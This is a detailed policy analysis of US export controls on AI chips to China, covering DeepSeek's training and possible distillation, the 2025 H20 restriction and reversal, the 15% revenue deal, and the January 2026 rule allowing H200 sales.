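### Whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. In late January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. *DeepSeek breaks through cost barrier in AI race* describes similar suspicions among American AI experts and DeepSeek's reply that distillation is a common technique.

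Guo and colleagues were more specific in the Nature version. They wrote that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from those models indirectly. They denied deliberately adding OpenAI's answers during the last phase of V3's main training. Outsiders cannot check this, because DeepSeek published the model's weights but not its training data.

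Distillation could explain part of V3's quality, but it is a poor explanation for R1-Zero's improvement in mathematics, which came from rewards for correct answers. If DeepSeek did distill OpenAI's models, it benefited from computation on OpenAI's chips, which the controls could not have prevented. Distillation would also mean that matching a leading model is cheaper than building the first one, so R1's low cost would be a poor guide to what China would need to take the lead.

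### Had the controls failed?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the market fall, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. It said Chinese engineers were learning to use limited computing power more efficiently, while American companies were losing sales for little gain in AI leadership.

The critics had a good case against the October 2022 rule. BIS had wanted to keep China from training advanced models, but DeepSeek trained one on the H800, a chip that BIS had left unrestricted. If Nvidia's account is accurate, nobody had to break the law. The H800 was legal only because it had a slower link. Working around that link took some engineering and part of each chip's capacity, but DeepSeek was still able to use 2,048 of the chips together.

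R1 is much weaker evidence against the October 2023 update, which restricted the H800. Suppose DeepSeek could have bought only H20s, which do arithmetic at about 15% of the H800's speed. At the same share of peak speed, 2,048 H20s would have needed about a year for V3's main training instead of 54 days. Finishing in 54 days would have taken about 13,700 H20s. At $10,000 to $20,000 a chip, those would have cost $137 million to $274 million, compared with $20 million to $41 million for the H800s. The H20 would probably do somewhat better than this because its links are fast relative to its arithmetic speed.

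The 2023 rule would therefore have made V3 several times slower or more expensive to train, but not impossible. It also came too late to affect the chips DeepSeek already had. By the rough estimate given earlier, China had probably received 50,000 to 500,000 A800s and H800s by then, and the 2,048 H800s were at most about 4% of that total.

Defenders of the controls can misuse this argument by blaming every Chinese success on the last loophole, so that no result could count against the controls. They need to predict what will happen once the loophole closes. Amodei did this, and he expected the gap in computing power between DeepSeek and American companies to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters.

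### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Liang gave this idea some support in the 2024 interview. Asked why DeepSeek worked on the structure of its models instead of copying an existing one, he said the company wanted stronger models "with limited resources". The V3 report also describes much work to get more out of each chip.

But the H800 differed from the H100 mainly in the speed of NVLink, and most of DeepSeek's savings had little to do with that. Mixtures of experts and 8-bit arithmetic save money for anyone, as does DeepSeek's method of compressing the intermediate results that a model stores for each conversation. According to the Chinese interviewer, this compression cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. American companies with plenty of chips were looking for savings too, since a more efficient method lets them train a better model for the same money.

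Liang also estimated in mid-2024 that Chinese companies needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same results. He thought weaker model designs and training methods doubled the amount they needed, and less efficient use of data doubled it again. The controls had been in place for almost two years by then, so his estimate is evidence against the idea that scarcity had already given China an advantage in efficiency. DeepSeek may have closed the gap by the end of the year, but scarcity need not be the reason. Amodei thought the main reason was that the company had good engineers.

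Critics who claim that the controls sped China up would need to show that DeepSeek would have made less progress with more chips, and R1 does not show this. They have a better long-term argument, which is that the controls push Chinese companies to support Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. R1 does not support that argument either, because DeepSeek trained it entirely on Nvidia chips.

### Amodei's defence of the controls

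In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that R1 made the controls more important. He was not a neutral judge, because he had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier and they would hold back one of his company's competitors. He still praised DeepSeek's engineering, and he considered V3 a more significant achievement than R1, which he thought essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1.

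He first claimed that V3 was no cheaper to train than people should have expected. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged that V3 was about a factor of two behind the American models of a year earlier, so a training cost eight times lower than theirs would be normal. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, an eighth of that would be $3.75 million, which is less than V3's $5.6 million.

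This depends heavily on Amodei's guess of a fourfold improvement each year. In 2020, his team published an estimate of 1.68 times a year from better algorithms. At that rate, with the same allowance for quality, the expected cost would be about $9 million, and V3 would be clearly cheaper than the trend. Amodei thought progress had sped up since 2020 and noted that the older figure left out hardware and more efficient use of it. He was probably right that the rate had risen, but his argument does not establish that it had reached four times a year.

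Amodei was more convincing about what companies do with savings. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, a model that used to cost $100 million to train costs $50 million. He expected companies to keep spending the $100 million and train a better model. DeepSeek had published its methods, so American companies could use them on far more chips than DeepSeek had.

If an American company has 100,000 chips, a Chinese one has 10,000, and both adopt a method that makes each chip four times as productive, they will have the equivalent of 400,000 and 40,000 old chips. The American company is still ahead by a factor of ten, so the method doesn't hurt a policy of keeping the largest possible lead. But if some military use needs a model that takes the equivalent of 30,000 old chips to train, the Chinese company can now build it. R1 therefore did more to undermine the aim of keeping certain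 abilities from China's military than Jake Sullivan's aim of keeping a large lead. Officials had given both as reasons for the controls.

Amodei's last argument was that large numbers of chips would be harder to smuggle than small ones. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He did not think the controls were designed to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands. He wrote that a smuggler might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

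Amodei also took DeepSeek's mixed fleet as a sign that the controls were working, because otherwise the company would have bought only H100s. This argument is much less persuasive. The H800 was nearly as good as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes, and Amodei wrote that the company was not much more short of chips than its American competitors. The mixed fleet shows that the controls affected which chips DeepSeek bought, but it is little evidence that they had held the company back by January 2025.

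### Liang on the shortage

In the 2024 interview, well before R1 made DeepSeek famous, Liang said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since he was not raising money and a shortage did not make his company look stronger. His remark is good evidence that the controls constrained DeepSeek, even though the company could still train V3.

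The leaked minutes from 2026 contain a broader claim. Yicai Global quotes Liang as telling investors that every difference between China and the United States in talent, models and applications came down to computing power. He attributed China's shortage to both export restrictions and lower investment. This time he was asking for money, which gave him a reason to stress what more computing power could do. Still, if the minutes are accurate, Liang largely accepts the scale premise, that AI capability depends on having enough advanced chips, even though his company is the one most often cited against it.

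### What R1 supports

R1 is strong evidence that the 2022 threshold was in the wrong place. It also shows that a skilled Chinese company could come close to the leading models with a fairly small cluster, without tens of thousands of chips. V3's main training took about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the Framework would have controlled a model's weights, and about a fifteenth of what the most advanced models had used, on Perkins Coie's estimate.

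But DeepSeek was following other companies. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months before R1, and Amodei put V3 close to American models that were seven to ten months older. R1 did not show that a company with few chips could get ahead and stay there. It also did not weaken the substitution premise, because DeepSeek had used American chips, not Chinese ones.

R1 also made inference more important, because reasoning models write long answers. The mathematics examples that DeepSeek used to train R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens, against 1,400 for general questions. Reinforcement learning also required inference. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, with 512 answers at each step. This made the H20 more valuable, since it suited inference and China could still buy it freely.

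### What Washington concluded

President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry on the day Nvidia's shares fell. Two days later Howard Lutnick, his nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and found ways round the controls, and he promised tougher enforcement. In April the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report that cited claims that DeepSeek had tens of thousands of restricted chips. The committee also thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had distilled American models, and called for stronger controls.

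Lutnick and the committee both put much of the blame on evasion, but the training runs that DeepSeek documented point to a problem with the 2022 threshold. If Nvidia delivered the H800s before October 2023, a better threshold would have kept them from DeepSeek, while better enforcement would not have. The committee's leaders, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, did address the thresholds. At the end of January they asked the White House to consider restricting the H20, and the administration restricted it in April.

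## The H20: blocked in April 2025, allowed again in July

The Trump administration restricted the H20 by writing to Nvidia, as the Biden administration had done with the A100 and H100 in August 2022. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to send H20s to China, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. NPR reported on 9 April that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the chip after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, dined at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's club in Florida. In July the government promised to grant the licences, and in August it asked for a share of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy the chip.

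### A limit on memory bandwidth

BIS published no rule, so the terms became public through a stock market filing by Nvidia. The licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip matching its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two (Nvidia, 2025). It applied to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered in them. The Commerce Department confirmed that AMD's MI308 also needed a licence, Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

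For the first time, the government was restricting an AI processor because of how fast it could read its memory, which the October 2023 update had not limited. But 3A090 did not change. The new limit existed only in letters to particular companies, so a chipmaker that had not received one could not look it up.

Nvidia designed another chip to comply with the export limits. In July Huang announced a "fully compliant" RTX PRO processor for China, widely believed to be the 6000D, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*. Reuters later reported that its memory bandwidth was 1.398 terabytes a second, just under a limit of 1.4 terabytes. That is about a third of the H20's bandwidth.

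The government's stated reason for the letter was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, urged BIS to use the same legal route, blocking H20 shipments under the supercomputer section of the regulations. An H20 can do about 44 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, so roughly 4,500 of them in one hall would reach the 2022 threshold of 200 quadrillion. That is a small cluster by the standards of large Chinese internet companies.

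Nvidia first expected the letter to cost it $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. Nvidia (2025) reported in May that the charge was $4.5 billion. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter in the ten weeks before the letter, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose a further $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. The lost sales would total $10.5 billion, or 700,000 to 1,050,000 H20s at an assumed price of $10,000 to $15,000 a chip.

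### Why reasoning models made the H20 more valuable

Chinese demand for the H20 had been rising since R1 came out. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, increased their orders because so many people wanted to use DeepSeek's models, according to a Reuters report that Nellis cites. The H20 was unusually well suited to running R1.

R1's size was one reason. The model has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. A server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model. A server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes, so R1 needs a second server or further compression.

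The other reason was the length of R1's answers. The H20 processes prompts slowly but generates answers quickly, so it does better as answers get longer.

The table below shows this for a single user who sends R1 a 10,000-token prompt. The two answer lengths, 1,400 and 6,100 tokens, are the averages for general questions and for mathematics in the examples DeepSeek used to train R1. The third column is for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, and is based on SemiAnalysis' estimates of its speed. All times are for eight chips running at their peak rates, and don't account for the H100 server's shortage of memory.

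| | H20 | H100 | Huawei 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second, trillions | 148 | 989 | 780 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 96 | 80 | 128 |
| Memory bandwidth, trillion bytes a second | 4.0 | 3.35 | 3.2 |
| Reading the prompt, seconds | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total with a 1,400-token answer, seconds | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Total with a 6,100-token answer, seconds | 7.7 | 8.5 | 8.9 |

Of the three chips, the H20 is the slowest at generating short answers but the fastest at generating long ones. R1 moved a lot of Chinese AI work towards long answers, which made the H20 better suited to that work.

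The H20's best case is serving one user at a time. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports that its wait between tokens is 25% shorter than the H100's, but only when a chip serves few users at once.

Huawei's 910C has better specifications than its reputation in Washington suggested. It has five times the H20's arithmetic speed and a third more memory, so it should be much better for training. Even the older 910B had more than twice the H20's arithmetic speed. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, the 910B had about a third of the H100's arithmetic speed at a third of the price.

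Chinese companies nevertheless kept ordering Nvidia's chips, partly because most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving to Huawei's equivalent means rewriting and retesting code. Huawei also had few chips to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia is estimated to have sold about a million H20s in 2024.

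### Magnets and the July reversal

On 14 July Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that American officials had assured it of licences, Wccftech reported. The licence requirement stayed in place, but the government now intended to approve the applications. This change needed no new rule and left officials free to attach conditions.

The next day Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave a reason that had little to do with AI: "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." On 4 April China had begun requiring export licences for seven rare earth metals and the magnets made from them, in response to Trump's new tariffs. These magnets go into electric motors, missiles and car parts, and China makes most of the world's supply. Ford shut a factory in Chicago for a week in May because it could not get enough magnets.

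American and Chinese negotiators agreed to a truce in Geneva in May. Each side then accused the other of breaking it, and they restored it in London in June. By then the United States had also restricted exports of chip-design software and jet engine parts, and it lifted those restrictions as China began shipping rare-earth magnets. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, denied in June that Washington was trading chips for rare earths. In July he described the H20 as a "negotiating chip" that the two sides had used in Geneva and London.

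Bargaining over rare earths explains the timing well and probably most of the decision. If officials had concluded that the H20 was harmless, they could have published an assessment or answered the concern raised in April about supercomputers. They did neither, and the chip had not changed. Lutnick's and Bessent's accounts are also fairly believable because they were awkward to give, since American governments had long insisted that export controls were about security and not open to bargaining.

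Huang had also lobbied for months and met Trump at the White House a few days before the announcement. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, had argued since the spring that the United States should want the world to use American chips, and the administration had abandoned the Framework for AI Diffusion partly for that reason. This view made the H20 easy to concede. But the Institute for Progress notes that Trump later refused to include the B30A, a more advanced Nvidia chip, in trade negotiations with China.

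### Fifteen per cent

Licences began to arrive in August, under an unusual agreement that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Huang had persuaded him to accept less. Huang's account of a similar negotiation over the H200 chip emerged only in December 2026, when he told lawmakers that Trump had first asked for 50%, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*.

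Fortune (2025) reported that Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China. On the $8 billion in quarterly sales that Nvidia had expected to lose, the government's share would have been $1.2 billion a quarter, six times BIS's 2023 annual budget.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that export controls "aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either". If the H20 endangered national security, a payment to the Treasury did not make the chip safer, and if it was safe, Nvidia should not have needed a licence. The payment also gave the government a financial reason to approve sales that its officials were supposed to judge on security grounds.

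Lawyers also objected under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application. A defender could argue that the 15% was a share of later sales, unrelated to the cost of processing, but that is hard to maintain if the government would have refused the licence without the payment.

The second problem is the Constitution's rule that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court held that a federal charge on cargo leaving American ports was a tax under this clause because it rose with the value of the goods instead of matching the port services that exporters used. A fixed percentage of revenue also rises with the value of the goods.

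The government had a better answer here. TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan, so a chip shipped from there to China may never pass through an American state. A court would also have had to decide whether a payment that a company had agreed to was a tax. No court decided this, because the two companies with the clearest right to sue had accepted the deal to get their licences.

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said in August that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics. The department never published a regulation. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to the stock market regulator, refers only to an "expectation" that officials had expressed. Nvidia warned investors that any request for a percentage of its revenue might expose it to lawsuits, according to Fortune.

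For the H200, the government later collected its 25% through an import tariff instead, charged when the chips enter the United States for a required inspection (Nvidia, 2026). A tariff is neither a licence fee nor, at least in form, a tax on exports, which suggests that someone in the government took the legal objections seriously.

### Beijing's response

The Chinese foreign ministry responded to the July announcement by repeating its usual complaint about turning trade and technology into weapons, Geopolitechs reported. Chinese companies were more enthusiastic. Nvidia ordered another 300,000 H20s from TSMC that month to meet demand, adding to its already large stock, according to Reuters.

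On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track the chip or turn it off. Nvidia denied it. The regulator cited American proposals to require location tracking in exported chips. Some supporters of tighter controls favoured tracking as a way to catch smugglers, and the Institute for Progress, for example, wanted BIS to encourage chipmakers to adopt it. No tracking requirement was in force, but the proposals gave Beijing a plausible reason to be suspicious.

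In August, Chinese officials pressed companies in China to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and asked some of them why they needed it when they could buy Chinese chips. Later that month, Nvidia told several suppliers to stop work on the chip. In September, the regulator reportedly told large companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D as well. By December, The National (2025) was citing reports that China had blocked imports of the H20 because of an official investigation.

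On 27 August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that some Chinese customers had licences but that the company had shipped nothing under them. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), she estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if the political problems eased. It sold about $50 million worth. The government's 15% of that would be $7.5 million.

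Nvidia did find one large buyer elsewhere. It sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China that needed no licence.

The security questions, even if sincere, do not explain Beijing's behaviour very well. Officials also discouraged purchases of a different Nvidia chip and told companies to consider Chinese alternatives, as a government would if it wanted to guarantee customers for its own chipmakers. Lutnick's remarks may have contributed to their decision. In July he said on television that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found this insulting.

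### Dependence against denial

Lutnick's remark was a crude version of an argument that Huang had been making all year. Dyos (2025) reported that Huang said it was important for Chinese developers to work on Nvidia's systems "or at least on American technology". Software written for CUDA runs best on Nvidia's chips, so each developer who uses it adds to the tools and trained engineers that attract more developers. If a large share of the world's AI developers moved to Huawei's system, it would start to attract others in the same way. Sacks added that a ban would give Huawei the entire Chinese market, which it could use to grow and then compete abroad.

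Chinese developers depended on Nvidia. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips, met persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. But this dependence is useful to Washington only while Beijing tolerates it. Beijing had had a plan for self-reliance in chips since 2014, and in trade talks it reportedly asked the United States to relax the controls on the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei needed, which suggests that it was not content to rely on Nvidia.

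Huang himself weakened the argument in July. He told Chinese state television that China's AI would advance with or without Nvidia, according to Geopolitechs (2025). He may have been flattering his hosts. But if he meant it, the United States had little to gain from China's dependence on Nvidia, which China could end without much harm to itself.

The argument later fared worse than its critics had predicted. In 2026 Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market at practically zero, down from around 70%, according to BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'*. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes Chinese processors taking over the market even after Washington had allowed sales of a better chip, while Beijing decided import applications one by one.

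Huang and Sacks's reply is that the April letter did the damage. Chinese companies that had planned around the H20 learned that Washington could cut off the supply overnight, and sensible buyers would remember that when the licences came back. This is plausible, and buyers had been nervous since 2023. It means that the July 2025 policy was not a clean test of dependence, and that dependence requires American policy to stay steady for years. These controls had changed every few months.

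The claim about Huawei's market was weak for a different reason. Huawei could already sell every AI chip it made. If it made 200,000 910Cs in 2025, they would have had about 16% of the memory bandwidth of a million H20s. Most H20 sales would therefore have added to China's computing power without taking a customer from Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly argued that Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia. In December, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, told Lutnick that evidence pointed to Taiwan and South Korea as the origin of Huawei's best chip (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2025).

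Sacks's argument is stronger over five or ten years, because a chipmaker with assured customers can borrow money to expand production. But Beijing could assure Huawei of customers by keeping Nvidia out of China, and the US decision to allow sales did nothing to prevent that.

Opponents of the sales focused on inference, or running models, which the Institute for Progress warned had become central to improving them. In July 2025, 20 former officials and security specialists wrote to Lutnick asking him to reverse the decision. They included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, who again opposed selling advanced chips to China in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026).

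Moolenaar made the argument in Congress and at two events in July, where he called the resumed sales a threat to American dominance, according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). He also said the H20 played an important part in DeepSeek's rise. That is doubtful for R1, which DeepSeek trained on H800s, although the company may well have used H20s to serve its customers. Other Chinese companies did train on the chip. Tencent, for example, said in the notes published with one of its language models that it had trained the model on H20s.

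The opponents' most original argument was about memory. The December 2024 limit on HBM did not cover memory already attached to a processor, so each H20 still brought some into China. A million H20s would contain as much HBM as 750,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. HBM was also scarce everywhere, so any stack used in an H20 was unavailable for a chip that an American company might buy. This scarcity argument applied to the 300,000 H20s that Nvidia ordered in July, but not to those already in its warehouses, because nobody could practically remove and reuse their memory.

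Nobody can say how much harm the resumed sales would have done, because hardly any took place. Nvidia claimed on social media that the H20 restrictions "didn’t slow China", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn’t stop China’s AI progress*. The evidence was that Chinese companies kept releasing good models. But the American block lasted three months, and those companies were using chips they had bought earlier. A shortage of 700,000 to a million chips would take longer to have a visible effect, and would first reduce the number of users a company could serve.

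The opponents had seen no sign that Beijing would slow its own chipmaking in return for H20s, and it didn't. But like Lutnick, they wrongly expected China to take the chips gladly.

Nvidia also argued that lost Chinese sales would weaken American technology. In May 2025 Huang called the export controls a failure and said the H20 write-off was as big as many semiconductor companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). Despite the loss, Nvidia's research spending grew. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, when it sold no H20s to Chinese customers, the company spent $4.3 billion on research and development, 39% more than a year before. A year later its quarterly revenue had doubled to $96 billion, and Chinese purchases of its Hopper data-centre chips made up less than 1% of its data-centre sales.

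## The January 2026 rule allowing H200 sales to China

While Beijing was keeping the H20 out, President Trump offered China a much better chip. On 8 December 2025 he announced on social media that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. According to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), Trump wrote that he had told Chinese President Xi Jinping and that Xi "responded positively". AMD and Intel would get the same terms. Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the next generation, Rubin, stayed off limits.

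A person familiar with the decision told Reuters that officials saw the H200 as a compromise between selling Blackwell chips and selling nothing. They thought selling nothing would help Huawei. This was the dependence argument again, but officials also seem to have thought that Huawei was catching up. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a press report that White House officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system as good as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips.

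The two systems are named for the number of AI chips they contain. If the finding was right, Huawei needed 384 chips to match 72 of Nvidia's, more than five times as many. Huawei could make enough chips in 2025 for at most about 520 of its systems, based on the estimate that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Congress. Comparing single systems therefore made Huawei look much closer to Nvidia than it was.

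### Limits drawn around two chips

BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. For exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more still needed a licence for China, because the rule did not change 3A090. BIS had previously used memory bandwidth to control AI processors only by letter, not in a published rule.

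BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualified, and both fit closely under the limits:

| | H20 | H200 | MI325X | January 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2368 | 15,824 | about 20,900 | 21,000 |
| TPP as a multiple of the 2023 line (4800) | 0.5 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 4,000 | 4,800 | 6,000 | 6,500 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 96 | 141 | 256 | None |

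The MI325X's TPP is within half a per cent of the limit. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of about 36,000, is far above it. The H100 also fell below both limits, so it could now qualify for case-by-case review, although the government had stopped its sale to China by letter in August 2022.

The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory. It has 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic speed, and a server of eight H200s would train GPT-3 about 5.5 times as fast as a server of eight H20s, by the estimate used earlier. Reuters reported that the Institute for Progress put the H200's advantage over the H20 at almost six times.

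The H200 is also faster than the H20 at generating long answers, which is the H20's main strength. Running DeepSeek's R1 at peak speed, eight H200s would need about 6 seconds to read a 10,000-token prompt and write a 6,100-token answer, compared with 7.7 seconds for eight H20s. American companies still had Blackwell chips, which the Institute for Progress estimated were 1.5 times as fast as the H200 for training and five times as fast for inference.

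### The conditions

A chip below both limits qualified for case-by-case review only if the exporter certified that the sale met a list of conditions. The most important condition capped the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau at 50% of the total TPP of that product shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The count ran from the product's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to those US customers by then, it could export up to 500,000.

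This made it very hard to design another chip for the Chinese market. A chip that Nvidia sold only in China would have no American sales, so its allowance would be zero. BIS also required a chip to be on sale in the United States already when the rule came out. These conditions addressed the problem of chips designed for China, such as the A800, the H800 and the H20, better than any of the earlier thresholds had.

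Exporters had to show that Chinese orders would not delay any American order, including orders for their other advanced chips. The sales also could not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Taken literally, this is a demanding test while customers are waiting for Blackwell chips. But it does not cover high-bandwidth memory, which every H200 uses and which was also scarce.

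Before export, an independent laboratory had to test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips' TPP, memory and connections were no better than the application stated. The laboratory had to be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The testing guarded against a manufacturer shipping a faster chip than it had declared, but not against misuse after delivery.

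BIS relied on the Chinese buyer to control who used the chips. The exporter had to certify that the chips were not for military or weapons use, describe the buyer's physical security, and explain how the buyer would screen its own customers. If the buyer planned to rent out the chips, the exporter also had to list any intended remote users who were in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or were owned by companies based there. For a large Chinese cloud company, the list could include most of its customers.

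A buyer that rented out chips also had to promise not to transfer the weights of any model trained on them to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which runs a cloud business and publishes open-weight models, from releasing a model it had trained on H200s unless BIS agreed. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications, but most of the evidence about who was using the chips would be inside Chinese data centres. The cap on sales was much easier to check because Nvidia and AMD have shipping records.

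### Why the chips had to pass through the United States

The rule allowed case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. Applications to send the same chips to China from anywhere else remained under a presumption of denial (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips had to enter the United States first to qualify for case-by-case review, which allowed the government to tax them as imports.

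President Trump imposed a 25% tariff the day after BIS issued the rule. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) set the tariff under a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the tariff covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, which includes the H200. It also covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s, which includes the MI325X.

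Chips for American data centres, research, startups, repairs and government use were exempt, so the tariff applied mainly to chips imported for re-export. Importers can normally reclaim nearly all of a duty when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation ruled out that refund. An importer would pay $5,000 in duty on an H200 valued at $20,000, even if it re-exported the chip.

The testing condition also makes it harder to avoid the tariff by using a foreign trade zone, where companies can hold goods without paying duty. BIS required the laboratory to work in the "customs territory" of the United States, which legally excludes these zones.

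The proclamation justified the tariff by citing America's dependence on foreign chips, but that poorly explains a tax that spared chips used in America and fell on those bound for China. A White House official had given Reuters a simpler explanation in December, that the government would collect Trump's 25% as an import tax. An importer could therefore object, as lawyers had to the 15% on H20 sales, that the tariff was really an unconstitutional tax on exports.

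### A weaker definition of the lead

According to the rule's preamble, the conditions were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". The cap nearly guaranteed this for the H200, since China could import at most half as many as American customers had bought. Americans were also buying Blackwell chips, which China could not legally import.

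But staying ahead is a much less ambitious aim than Jake Sullivan's 2022 goal of as large a lead as possible. A country with half as many H200s as the United States would still be behind, but much closer than with none. Kessler defended the rule on other grounds, saying in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The new policy applied only to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wanted H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS would still presume that the licence should be denied. A Chinese company could therefore find it easier to get American chips into Shenzhen than into a subsidiary abroad. The preamble does not explain this difference, although a chip in China counts towards the 50% cap.

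### Approvals without deliveries

Chinese customers had reportedly ordered about two million H200s by January (The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*). Chinese customs then blocked the chip. About two weeks later, Beijing conditionally allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy a total of more than 400,000, but one source said the terms were so restrictive that the companies were not placing orders (The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200*). On 24 February, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026).

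According to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), BIS had meanwhile approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs by 11 May, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell in 21 applications. The approved chips would have at least as much arithmetic capacity as 5.9 million H20s, about six times the number Nvidia is estimated to have sold in 2024.

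EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the largest known approvals:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

Press reports disagree about whether Washington allowed each company 75,000 or 100,000 chips. The 75,000 figure recurs, which suggests that it was the limit for each licence in May and that ByteDance and Tencent doubled their allowance by applying through both manufacturers. A licence for 75,000 chips covers about 37 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

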